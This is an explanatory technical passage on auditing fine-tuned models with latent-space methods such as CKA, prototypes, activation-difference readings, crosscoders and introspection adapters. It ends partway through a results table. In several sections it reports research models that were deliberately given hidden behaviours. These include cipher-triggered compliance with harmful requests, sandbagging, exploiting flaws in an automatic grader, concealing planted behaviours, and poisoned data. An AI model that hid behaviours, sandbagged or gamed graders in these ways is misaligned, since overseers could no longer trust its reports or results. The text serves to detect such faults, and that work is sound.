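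The usual way to compute Mahalanobis distance for a classifier uses one centre per class and a single covariance matrix for all classes, as *ReMaD* (2026) explains. This assumes that every class forms an ellipsoid of the same shape. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) compared Mahalanobis distance with ordinary distance for detecting requests that a dialogue system was not built to handle, and Mahalanobis distance did much better.

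However, it needs a lot of data. The covariance matrix for 768 activations contains 295,296 different numbers, and it has no inverse when there are 768 comments or fewer. In that case, the developers can't use the formula unless they reduce the number of dimensions or add a small constant to the variances.

The classifier may also be right about an unusual comment. Suppose it misjudges 100 of 10,000 comments, and flagging by distance catches 80 of those but also 5% of the other 9,900. Of the 575 flagged comments, only 14% are errors. The flagged comments are a good place to start reading, but the share of comments flagged is not an error rate.

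### Prototypes of ordinary decisions

A single ellipsoid describes a class badly if the class contains several distinct kinds of input. Suppose that, along one direction, threats lie around −4 and racist jokes around 4, each with a variance of 1. The centre of the class is 0, so a comment at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, although hardly any training comment lies there. A density model estimates instead how common points are in each region. The most widely used one, a Gaussian mixture, adds up several bell-shaped distributions:

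p(x) = λ₁N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + λ₂N(x; μ₂, Σ₂) + …

where each N is a normal distribution with its own centre and covariance, and the weights λ add up to 1. With one distribution for the threats and one for the jokes, the density at 0 is about 1,500 times lower than at −4 or 4.

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, combined such a mixture with local explanations. An activation shows that the network has detected a feature, but not that the feature affected the decision. Their method, prototypical concept-based explanations or PCX, therefore replaces activations with attributions to the neurons of an inner layer. It works as follows:

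1. Choose a layer of an image network and treat each of its neurons as the detector of one concept, such as feathers or water.
2. For every training picture of a class, use layer-wise relevance propagation to calculate how much each neuron contributed to the output for that class. The result is a list of numbers, the relevance vector ν.
3. Fit a Gaussian mixture to the relevance vectors of the class. The centre μᵢ of each distribution is a prototype, a typical way of reaching that verdict. To make it visible, show the training picture closest to it.
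4. For a new picture, calculate ν and its log-likelihood, log p(ν), under the mixture for the predicted class. A low value means that the network reached its decision in an unusual way.
5. Subtract the nearest prototype. In ν − μᵢ, large positive numbers mark concepts that the network used more than usual, and large negative numbers mark concepts it used less.

In one example, a picture that the network classified as a flamingo had a slightly low likelihood. Compared with the prototype, the network had relied more on water and less on the colour red. For the comment classifier, suppose a prototype of abusive comments has a relevance of 4 for insults and 0.5 for group names. A flagged comment with a relevance of 1 for insults and 4 for group names differs from it by −3 and +3.5, and a moderator can use these differences to decide what to look at.

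Dreyer and colleagues tested whether relevances describe decisions better than activations do. They took groups of eight similar animal classes, such as cats, made one prototype for each class and assigned new pictures to the closest one. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. They also measured how well the likelihood picked out pictures of other, related animals. The score for this test is the chance that such a picture looks more unusual than an ordinary one, so guessing scores 50%. The results, averaged over several layers, were:

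| Test | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class, relevances | 56.4% | 66.5% | 71.3% |
| Correct class, average activations | 24.8% | 41.6% | 36.1% |
| Outlier detection, relevances | 70.9% | 78.8% | 82.8% |
| Outlier detection, average activations | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.2% |

Relevances did much better in both tests. This may be partly because each relevance vector explains the output for a particular class and so carries information about that class.

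In another test, networks trained on 200 species of birds had to recognise pictures of rooms, textures and other unrelated things as unfamiliar. PCX scored 98.0% on average, and the Mahalanobis distance on activations scored 80.8%. Most of the gap came from LSUN, a set of pictures of scenes. Without it, the averages were 97.4% and 91.7%. For networks trained on two broader collections of pictures, a method that uses only the network's output scores did slightly better than PCX.

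The prototypes also revealed shortcuts. In the "carton" class of ImageNet, the most characteristic concept was a grey Chinese watermark covering the whole picture. A picture with the watermark therefore counts as an ordinary carton, and its high likelihood doesn't reveal the shortcut. The researchers found it by looking at the prototype itself. Among the unusual decisions, they found a cluster of pictures of cats in cartons, where the network used cat features as evidence for a carton. A blurry picture of a scene also passed as an ordinary "Windsor tie", because many training pictures of ties had a low resolution and the network had learned to associate blur with ties.

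The comment classifier could have the same fault and still pass this kind of check. If it learned during fine-tuning that group names indicate abuse, its prototype for abusive comments would assign high relevance to group names. Wrongly flagging a harmless comment about Muslims would then look like a typical decision. The developers have to inspect the prototypes and reject illegitimate ones before they can take reassurance from a high likelihood.

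*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said et al., 2026) applies PCX to two networks that analyse drone pictures of floods, one that marks flooded areas and one that finds cars. Four prototypes divided the car detector's training decisions into white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry cars. The blurry group covered 11% of the examples, and its relevance vector was nearly opposite to the average for all cars, with a similarity of −0.98 on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers suggest warning users when a new detection falls into this group. They used a layer at the very start of the network, which may be why colour played such a large part. For flooded areas they used ten prototypes, which distinguished, for example, long narrow floods from flooded plains and streets.

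In one validation picture, the detector mistook a window in a roof for a white car. PCX marked this decision as an outlier because the detector had relied unusually heavily on a concept that normally represents the side windows of white vehicles. The method should catch this kind of mistake, but the study was a small pilot, and one example does not show how many of the detector's errors PCX would mark as outliers. Dreyer and colleagues add that the covariances become unstable when a class has few examples, and that someone still has to choose the number of prototypes.

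### Probes

With the methods so far, the developers look for structure without specifying it in advance. A probe, the simple classifier that TCAV also uses, tests for one piece of information, such as whether a comment mentions a religious group. The developers must measure its accuracy on comments outside its training set, because a linear probe on 768 activations can usually fit any labelling of up to 769 comments perfectly, including a random one.

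Probes often reach high accuracy. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), probes on a robot-control model containing a 32-layer language model identified the robot's task with 97.7% to 100% accuracy by layer 8. A probe for group names would probably do as well, since the name is in the comment, but this would not mean that the classifier uses the name. Suppose the last layer has two activations, a for an insult and b for a group name, and the classifier's score is 9a. A probe can read the group name from b without error, yet changing b never changes the score. To find out whether the information matters, the developers have to change it and see whether the verdict changes, or at least measure the score's gradient in the probe's direction, as TCAV does.

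Low accuracy is not conclusive either, because a linear probe can miss information that is arranged in a more complicated way.

Probes can still help show when and where a model changed. Ciaperoni and colleagues propose training the same small probe at every layer of every saved checkpoint to map where and when a property became readable. They recommend repeating this with different random seeds and reworded prompts, and including properties that should not have changed as a control. For group names, the map may show no change, because the probe could be 100% accurate both before and after fine-tuning even though only the fine-tuned classifier uses the names.

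### Comparing two clouds with CKA

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) summarises in one number how similarly two models arrange the same inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing neural networks. Let X be a table of the reference model's activations with one row per comment and one column per activation, and let Y be the same table for the fine-tuned model. After subtracting each column's average from its entries, linear CKA is

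CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The same number results from listing how similar every pair of comments is within each model and then comparing the two lists. It ranges from 0 to 1, and 1 means that the arrangements match.

Rotating, shifting or evenly scaling the whole cloud doesn't change CKA, but stretching it in only one direction does. Kornblith and colleagues wanted CKA to detect such stretching because they proved that an index that ignores all of it cannot distinguish any two models when there are at least as many activations as inputs. Such an index would be useless with 768 activations and 500 comments.

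Because CKA ignores shifts, it can miss a change from fine-tuning that alters the model's decisions. Suppose the reference model places three comments at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 3), and fine-tuning adds (5, −2) to each. After subtracting the averages, both models have the points (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (0, 2), so CKA is exactly 1. But a classifier that flags a comment when its first activation exceeds 3 would flag none of the three before fine-tuning and all of them after. Constant offsets also occur in real models and can reveal the topic of the fine-tuning data, as the next section explains.

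The developers should therefore report both CKA and how far the centre moved. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) did so for several language models before and after training on instructions, in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*. In the largest, OLMo2-32B, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and fell only to about 0.94 at the end. The centre moved by less than 1 in most layers but by more than 12 within the last five. Activations also grow much larger in the last layers, so a shift of 12 is less significant than it sounds, but it would not have been visible from CKA alone.

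CKA can also fall when nothing important has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, took a network's activations for 10,000 pictures and moved those for one class further away from the rest. CKA quickly dropped to nearly 0, although one linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving the activations for a single picture far enough had the same effect. One very odd comment could therefore dominate the result, so the developers should check whether CKA changes much without the most extreme points.

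Davari and colleagues then trained a network to have whatever CKA values they chose between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. They could even make the table of values look like a Christmas tree or a sword, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to between 85.3% and 85.7%. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports language models whose outputs remained very similar despite low CKA, and concludes that only the outputs can show how much a model's function has changed.

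CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated data when there are many activations and few inputs, as *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains. A corrected version avoids this. For image networks, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions of CKA became stable with ten images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

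Shuffling the inputs in one of the two tables gives a baseline for the CKA expected without any real match. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, two layers of a robot model had a CKA of 0.79, compared with 0.02 after shuffling. To judge whether a drop is large, developers can fine-tune twice with different random seeds and see how much the two results differ, as *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) does. To find out which comments moved, they need a measure for single inputs. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) introduces one that takes an input's similarities to all the other inputs and compares them between the two models. It found that two models are more likely to disagree about unfamiliar inputs.

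### How fine-tuning reshapes latent space

Fine-tuning does not move all inputs equally. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, showed why with a simple linear model. Here is a version small enough to calculate by hand. The correct output is x₁ + x₂, and the pre-trained model computes the feature

z = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1

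A new output layer multiplies z by v, which starts at 0. In all the fine-tuning data, x₂ is 0.

Training only the output layer leads to v = 1, which is correct for every input. Fine-tuning also changes b₁, but b₂ gets no gradient because x₂ is always 0. With very small training steps, fine-tuning ends with b₁ ≈ 1.27 and v ≈ 0.79. Their product is 1, so the model is correct on all the training data. But for an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, it gives 0.79 instead of 1, because the output layer has adapted to a feature that changed for familiar inputs but not for unfamiliar ones.

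Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in image networks. Across ten datasets, fine-tuning the whole network gave an average accuracy of 85% on familiar kinds of pictures and 59% on unfamiliar kinds, while training only the output layer gave 83% and 66%. Training the output layer first and then the whole network moved the features 10 to 100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did, and accuracy on unfamiliar pictures was 10 percentage points higher.

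Later work found that the changes are usually largest in a network's last layers, as in OLMo2-32B. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* found that fine-tuning changed the final third of a robot model's layers and left the rest intact. Whether the output was discrete or continuous affected the late layers more than the set of training tasks did. In *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026), models fine-tuned for different Indian languages still represented English in compatible ways but differed strongly in the final layer when they produced the Indian languages.

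The amount of change depends on the task. *SliceFine* (2025) reports that CKA stayed high even in the final layer when a model learned to recognise paraphrases, but fell in the upper layers when it learned to judge sentiment or grammar. Early layers can also change. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* reports that further training on predicting the next word strongly changed layers 0 to 7, while training on filling in hidden words did not.

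Ordinary fine-tuning mostly changes the last layers, so finding the largest change there is weak evidence of a fault, and the medical-advice experiment therefore needed a control. Li and colleagues tested whether the layers that change most also matter most. To estimate how much each connection inside a fine-tuned model contributed to its performance, they masked key words in the input and calculated the effect of the resulting change in activations. The 400 most important connections preserved at least 90% of the performance and were concentrated in a few layers. These were often not the layers where attention patterns or activations had changed most. The size of a change was only weakly correlated with its importance.

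The important parts also helped explain side effects. Fine-tuning on one task usually made the models worse at a very different one, and the loss tended to be larger when the two tasks relied on the same parts. When Li and colleagues froze the shared parts during fine-tuning, the models recovered some of the lost performance. A map of the parts each task relies on may therefore be more useful to a developer worried about side effects than a map of the parts that changed.

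### Detecting unfamiliar inputs after fine-tuning

These changes affect how well distances in latent space can detect unfamiliar inputs. Before fine-tuning, texts from one domain tend to form a single cluster. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) found that fine-tuning splits this cluster into one for each class, which makes texts from other domains harder to distinguish from familiar ones. In one test, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar texts, the best fine-tuned model also accepted 24.8% of unfamiliar texts, while the model before fine-tuning accepted none.

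*Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* concluded the opposite, that fine-tuning on labelled data is crucial for good detection. The difference may depend on how unfamiliar the inputs are. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, the model before fine-tuning was the best at detecting texts from another domain but the worst at detecting unfamiliar texts from the same domain. Requests that a dialogue system cannot handle may resemble those it can, in which case it helps that fine-tuning has separated the classes. The Mahalanobis method also assumes that each class forms a cluster, which is more likely after training on the classes.

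The developers of the comment classifier can measure distances in both models' latent spaces. A news article or a recipe should stand out in the reference model's latent space, while a new type of insult on the same forum may be easier to spot in the fine-tuned model's. The developers can test this by leaving one known type of abuse out of the fine-tuning data and checking how often each distance flags it.

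## Reading what fine-tuning added from weights and activations

Probes and comparisons between groups test only for what developers think to check. Developers who don't suspect that group names affect the model won't collect comments with and without them. Other methods describe in words what fine-tuning changed inside the model, so that a person can compare the description with the intention. Some of these methods use a classifier's weights, some use activations, and others train the model to describe its own behaviour.

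### Words close to a classifier's weights

The last layer of a classifier stores a list of weights for each class and multiplies it by an input's embedding to get that class's score. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, compare these weights with words. Their method, BEE, needs a model that places inputs and words in the same latent space, such as CLIP for pictures. With M(c) for the embedding of a word or phrase c, it works as follows:

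1. Set the weights wₖ of each class k to M(name of class k).
2. Train these weights on the fine-tuning data and leave the rest of the model unchanged.
3. Collect words and phrases from the training data. For pictures, a captioning model describes them first.
4. Remove every concept that belongs to a class, using a language model and a dictionary of related words. For a bird classifier, the names of birds go and "forest" stays.
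5. Score each remaining concept for each class:

s(k, c) = wₖ · M(c) − minⱼ wⱼ · M(c)

where the minimum runs over all classes j.

6. Sort the concepts for each class by score and cut the list where the curve of scores bends most sharply.

Subtracting the minimum excludes concepts that are equally close to every class. For example, a comment classifier might have a latent space with only two dimensions, hostility and religion. The weights for "abusive" start at (1, 0) and those for "harmless" at (−1, 0). The word "mosque" lies at (0, 1), so its score for "abusive" starts at 0. If training moves the weights to (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.96, −0.28) respectively, the score for "mosque" becomes 0.6 − (−0.28) = 0.88. That would put the word high on the list for abusive comments, even if no test comment had exposed the problem.

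Păduraru and colleagues applied BEE to a classifier built on CLIP and trained on ImageNet. For the class "fire truck", the list included firemen. To test this, they had an image generator produce 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen, and checked by hand that the pictures showed what they should. They did the same for two other classes:

| Animal in the picture | Added concept | Correct without it | Correct with it | Wrong class suggested by the concept |
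|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100% | 5.3% | Fire truck, 93.4% |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster, 37.2% |
| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | Crossword, 36.6% |

None of the pictures contained a fire truck. An ordinary test set is unlikely to include a peafowl among firemen, so the classifier's errors on it would not have revealed this shortcut. A large second object of any kind might lower accuracy somewhat, but that would not explain why almost all the wrong answers were "fire truck".

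Other networks trained on ImageNet also did worse on the pictures with firemen. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 100% to 30.1%, and that of Swin-B, the most robust of ten networks, fell to 81.5%. Păduraru and colleagues take this as evidence that the shortcut comes from ImageNet, not CLIP. But accuracy alone does not show whether the other networks also answered "fire truck".

The score uses only the final weights, so it cannot show where a shortcut came from. For example, "firemen" and "fire truck" were probably close together in CLIP's latent space before training on ImageNet. To measure what fine-tuning added, developers can compute the same score with the starting weights and subtract it from the final score. In the mosque example, the starting score was 0, so the whole 0.88 came from training.

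BEE also works on text. In a classifier for chest X-ray reports, it linked the phrase "chest examination" to a normal result. Adding the phrase to every report reduced the share of real findings the classifier caught by 2.2%. On a large set of online comments, the concepts it linked to the offensive class included "hypocrisy", "troll" and "hate". A moderator would probably remove some of these from the list because they are legitimate signs of abuse.

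In a further experiment, the researchers removed every training example that contradicted a known shortcut, such as all pictures of waterbirds on land. They then trained classifiers with a penalty for placing one class closer than another to the concepts BEE had found. On the comments, accuracy in the worst group rose from 18.6% to 31.3%. It reached only 19.1% with randomly chosen concepts, which suggests that BEE had found relevant ones.

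The method can only find shortcuts that are named in a caption or keyword list, so it may miss a grey watermark or a certain style of punctuation. It also assumes that the final decision is linear in the embedding. Păduraru and colleagues defend this assumption with earlier evidence that shortcuts and proper features are usually linearly separable in the last layer. But the method scores each concept separately, so it could miss a group name that the classifier reacts to only in combination with another word. When developers fine-tune all layers of a model, the embeddings change too, so a list of shortcuts based on the original embeddings describes a different classifier from the one they will release.

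### Translating the average activation difference

As the previous section explained, CKA cannot detect a shift in which fine-tuning adds the same vector to the activations for every input. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that such shifts often reveal the topic of the fine-tuning data, even when measured on unrelated text.

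In their method, the activation difference lens, the researchers run both models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. At the middle layer, they take the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens and average it over all the texts. Averaging mostly cancels out whatever depends on a particular text and leaves what fine-tuning added to the activations on every text. The result is one list of numbers per token position, which the researchers read in two ways.

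A technique called Patchscope translates the list into words. It uses a prompt in which several words are each followed by an arrow and the same word again, and which ends in a question mark. At the question mark, a scaled copy of the average difference replaces the model's activations. The model continues the pattern by predicting words that correspond to the inserted numbers. Steering the fine-tuned model with the difference on everyday requests, using the largest multiple that still gives coherent text, shows its effect in whole sentences.

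One model had been trained only on sequences of numbers, which nevertheless gave it a preference for cats. For this model, Patchscope returned words such as "cat", "kitty" and "tiger". When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about cats. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "investments" and "high". At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning data across the types of model.

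To measure how useful these readings are, the researchers gave them to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained for. The models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned harmful advice, six hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one was the model that liked cats. The agent could also send prompts to both the reference model and the fine-tuned one. Another language model graded its answers from 1 to 5:

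| Readings | Prompts allowed | Broad objective found (grade 2 or more) | Specific details found (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Yes | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| No | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The readings were much more useful than 50 prompts. But to earn a grade of 2 on a model that had learned false facts about baking, the agent only had to identify baking as the topic, not which facts were false. A developer usually knows the topic of the fine-tuning data already and wants to know what else the model learned. Grades of 4 and above come closer to showing that, but the agent reached them for less than a third of the models.

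### Why these traces are so clear

Minder and colleagues suspect that the constant shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can reduce its errors by shifting its activations toward baking on every input. To test this, they took the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference and replaced it with the same component of the reference model's activations. This made predictions on the fine-tuning documents worse in all three models they tested. On unrelated text, predictions improved in two of the models, as expected if the shift is overfitting. In the third they became slightly worse, but similar replacements in random directions also made them worse.

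The explanation suggests mixing unrelated text into the training data as a remedy. Adding only 4,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 documents containing false facts weakened the traces considerably. With 40,000 ordinary texts, no agent averaged more than grade 2, and with 80,000, steered text was hardly more similar to the fine-tuning data than unsteered text. In some models, the added text also weakened the intended learning. The smallest Llama model lost its trace after the first 4,000 texts, but it also learned the false facts less firmly.

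For the models trained on harmful advice, mixing in ordinary chat also weakened the trace, but the models stayed almost as misaligned as before. So developers can't conclude from a faint trace that a model is sound. The poisoned fish recipes in the first section are a worrying case, because the lens would probably return only words about cooking. A change that occurs only under some condition has very little effect on an average. If it adds 8 to one activation on one text in a thousand, the average rises by 0.008.

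Ordinary fine-tuning is also much more varied than the training of these 33 models. Minder and colleagues compared three models with the chat versions their developers had made from them and found almost no readable trace. The only exception was a group of seven Chinese phrases, such as "on this basis", at one position in one model. They also examined three models fine-tuned on questions about medical, food and satellite images. Their traces were faint, but an agent given only the readings still did better than an agent given 50 prompts and no readings.

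In another test, the researchers compared the narrowly trained models with the version from before chat training, so the difference reflected both chat training and narrow fine-tuning. The narrow topic still stood out, and the agent did about as well as before. A developer who fine-tunes a chat assistant on car maintenance could therefore expect the lens to return words about cars. Words about finance would be a strong reason to recheck the data. The developer should expect to learn little from the lens about an assistant trained on thousands of different tasks.

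This limits what planted faults can show about a method. A model trained on a single topic may be easy to read because of that narrow training, not because the method is good at finding faults. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when planting a fault, as long as the model still learns the fault. The developers of the comment classifier can do the same when they calibrate any of the methods in this section.

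### Features that changed between models

An average difference mixes everything that fine-tuning added into one list of numbers. Sparse autoencoders can split these changes into separate features. In the simplest comparison, researchers run the same autoencoder on both models' activations and look for features whose strength changed most. However, this comparison can miss a feature that exists only in the fine-tuned model if the autoencoder learned its features from the reference model.

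A crosscoder learns one set of features for both models together. For each input it chooses a small number of active features, and it reconstructs each model's activations from them with a separate list of numbers, dᵢ, for each feature i and model. Comparing the lengths of these two lists shows which model a feature belongs to:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢ(reference)‖ / (‖dᵢ(reference)‖ + ‖dᵢ(fine-tuned)‖)

An R near 0.5 means both models use the feature. An R near 0 means the feature is specific to the fine-tuned model, and an R near 1 means fine-tuning removed it. If the feature's length is 1 in the base model and 3 in the fine-tuned model, R is 0.25, so fine-tuning made the feature stronger.

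*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary crosscoders do badly on narrow fine-tuning. A crosscoder is trained to reconstruct activations accurately overall, with only a limited number of features active at once. Frequent features that both models share reduce the error most, so the crosscoder learns those and leaves out a rare, small change, even if it has a large effect on behaviour.

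Their version reserves 80% of the features for differences between the models and adds a penalty for failing to reconstruct the activation difference Δ:

‖Δ − (D′ − D)z‖²

where z lists the strengths of the reserved features, and D and D′ contain their lists for the reference and fine-tuned models. They also train on answers that each model wrote to the same general prompts, since the answers differ where fine-tuning had an effect.

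Kassem and colleagues tested it on ten models with planted traits of the same kinds as those above. For each model, they took the three features with the most extreme values of R and strengthened or weakened them while the model answered unrelated questions such as "What is on your mind?" This reliably changed the planted behaviour. In a model with false beliefs about an abortion vote, one of the three features responded most strongly to words such as "Kansas", "majority" and "turnout".

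The method did better than comparisons based on sparse autoencoders, but only matched the activation difference lens. It also takes far more compute, since it trains on about 200 million tokens while the lens uses 50,000, five from each of 10,000 texts. It may have an advantage when a change occurs on only some inputs, because it can represent that change as a separate feature, whereas an average would dilute it. A test on conditional faults in models trained on mixed data would show whether it has this advantage in practice.

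Crosscoders can also compare models of different designs, for which subtracting activations makes no sense. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trained crosscoders on 100 million pairs of activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and checked the relevant features by steering. Developers without access to the reference model could use this approach to compare their own model with another, but they could not attribute the differences to fine-tuning.

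### Training a model to report what it learned

The developers could also ask the model what it learned. Untrained answers to such questions are unreliable, so Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to give better ones. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that developers can add to a model without changing the existing ones. The researchers built theirs in three steps:

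1. Fine-tune many copies of one reference model, each to have a different known behaviour. They made 682 copies in eight categories. One introduced errors whenever someone asked it to correct spelling, for example, and another played down fire risks.
2. Train a single adapter on these copies together, so that each copy, with the adapter added, describes its own behaviour when asked a general question. The main version used six of the eight categories.
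3. Show the adapter pairs of reports, one accurate and one less accurate or invented, and train it to prefer the accurate one.

Afterwards, developers can add the adapter to a new fine-tuned version of the same reference model and prompt it to describe what is unusual about itself. They don't need the fine-tuning data or a prior suspicion about what might be wrong. Preparing the adapter takes a lot of work, but applying it to another model takes little.

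The researchers tested the adapter on models unlike those it was trained on. On AuditBench, a benchmark of complete audits discussed in a later section, an AI investigator with the adapter identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of attempts, compared with 53% for the next best tool. The benchmark's 56 models had been trained not to admit their behaviour, but 50 of them described it correctly at least once with the adapter.

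Another test used nine models that gave normal answers to plain text but complied with harmful requests written in a cipher. The fine-tuning data would not have revealed this, because it consisted of harmless examples and encrypted text. The researchers summarised each model's reports into five guesses, and at least one guess contained the right behaviour for seven of the nine models. The reports described the willingness to comply with harmful requests but never mentioned the cipher.

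A third type of model had learned 52 ways to exploit flaws in an automatic grader. With the adapter, it admitted to 16 of them, compared with 2 without it. But it never described the aim behind them, which was to get high grades. A list of odd behaviors can help developers find a fault, but developers still have to work out what connects the behaviors.

### False reports

The main weakness of these adapters is that they report behaviours the model does not have. Shenoy and colleagues found a high rate of these false reports, which often repeat behaviours from the adapter's training. The problem is worst on the reference model, which has no new behaviours.

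Their test on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can, shows why this matters. For two models that did so, 33.0% of the reports mentioned something like sandbagging. For comparable models that did not, 15.8% did. Suppose one fine-tuned model in 20 sandbags. After a single such report, the probability that this model does is

(0.05 × 0.33) / (0.05 × 0.33 + 0.95 × 0.158) ≈ 10%

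The report has doubled the probability that the model has the fault, but the model is still most likely free of it. More reports help only to the extent that the false ones are independent, and an adapter prone to a particular mistake will tend to repeat it. The developers should therefore ask the same questions of a matching model without the fault, and count only the behaviours that come up more often in the model under examination.

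The adapter can also miss behaviours that the model had before the adapter was trained. When the researchers added two behaviours to a model after training an adapter, the adapter reported them in 22% and 26% of its answers. When the model already had the behaviours during the adapter's training, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. Comparisons of attributions before and after fine-tuning can likewise miss behaviours that were present before fine-tuning.

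### Using the fine-tuning data as well

An adapter trained on other models may not transfer to the one under examination. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, instead train a new adapter for each model, using that model's own fine-tuning data. Their method, SAR, first looks for a direction in latent space that represents what the model learned:

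v = average h(training prompts) − average h(neutral prompts)

Here h is the fine-tuned model's activations at the last token of a prompt, just before it answers. The adapter then learns to keep the activations pointing partly along v while the model answers general questions about its own behaviour. If h and v are too far apart, training adds a penalty of

max(0, 0.2 − cos(h, v))

where the cosine is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. This alone could make a model trained to switch to French answer in French instead of describing the habit. Another penalty therefore keeps the activations close to those for coherent English descriptions. The training answers, which contain no information about the behaviour, keep the model from refusing or drifting into another language.

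Kutsyk and Zieliński compared SAR with an introspection adapter on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a planted behaviour and one control without one. They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a success if at least one of the five answers described the right behaviour. For the control, the right answer was its slight tendency to reply at length. SAR succeeded on 66% of the questions on average, and the introspection adapter on 39%.

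The introspection adapter's average hides extreme differences between models. It succeeded on every question for a model that inserts French phrases into English answers, and on none for a model that switches to French entirely. Two of its perfect scores were for behaviours probably among its training examples. For the model with French phrases, its success rate fell from 100% to 10% when the researchers changed only the technical settings used to fine-tune that model. SAR stayed between 61% and 81%.

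SAR also gave fewer false reports. Across all eight models, 29% of its answers described a distinctive behaviour that the model did not have, compared with 59% for the introspection adapter. A language model labelled these answers. When independent raters checked its labels, the gap shrank, and the introspection adapter reported 1.3 to 1.7 times as many nonexistent behaviours as SAR.

SAR can be useful even to developers who have the fine-tuning data, because it can describe behaviour that went beyond that data. One model was fine-tuned on a version of the poisoned fish recipes and then gave harmful advice on other subjects too. One of its reports described a liking for "adding a dash of danger" to its replies. Another model was fine-tuned only to give wrong answers to trivia questions, and the automatic judge classed 420 of its 500 reports as describing a general tendency to say false things.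 However, the independent raters agreed with only about 30% of the reports that the judge had classed as general, so the true number is probably much lower.

To check that SAR does not simply repeat what is in the data, Kutsyk and Zieliński applied it to five checkpoints from one training run. The data was the same each time, but at the early checkpoints the model had not yet learned to switch to French when it saw the trigger, and SAR succeeded on at most 8% of the questions. Once the model had mostly learned the behaviour, SAR succeeded on more than 50%.

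Neither type of adapter reliably identifies what triggers a hidden behaviour. The model might correctly report that it switches to French but give a false trigger, such as being greeted in Spanish. Developers would then know what to look for in its answers, but they would still have to search for the prompts that cause the behaviour.

Developers often continue fine-tuning a model after training it to explain itself, so they need to know whether its explanations still match its behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer would change if they removed a hint or some other cue from the prompt. They took the correct explanations from the model as it was before this training, and used a penalty to limit changes in its other behaviour. That behaviour still changed a little, and where the old and new behaviour called for different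 explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour in 63% to 82% of cases, depending on the task. Without the penalty, its explanations matched the old behaviour better. Developers may therefore be able to reuse old explanations for training after a small update, but should not rely on them after a large one.

### Side effects that nobody planted

In almost all these tests, researchers had trained a behaviour into the model on purpose and then looked for it. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied side effects instead. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of two models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, that people had published on the sharing site Hugging Face for various purposes. They gave the reference models and the fine-tuned versions 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories,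 such as cyberattacks and fraud, and had a language model score how far each answer complied, from 1 to 5.

The change in a model's average score determines the correct report. If its average for cyberattacks rose from 1.40 to 1.65, an increase of 0.25, the model should report that it became slightly riskier in this category. Changes smaller than 0.08 in either direction count as no change, and changes of 0.60 or more count as substantial.

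The DAIA adapter separates what each layer of the reference model computes from what fine-tuning adds, and processes them as two inputs. The table shows how often several methods correctly judged whether a fine-tuned model had become safer, riskier or neither. None of these models were in the training data. The first row shows the accuracy of always choosing the most common answer in the training data.

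| Method | Qwen, familiar categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 64.6% | 53.7% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Probe on activations | 66.4% | 50.9% | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Introspection adapter | 71.6% | 52.7% | 47.0% | 43.6% |
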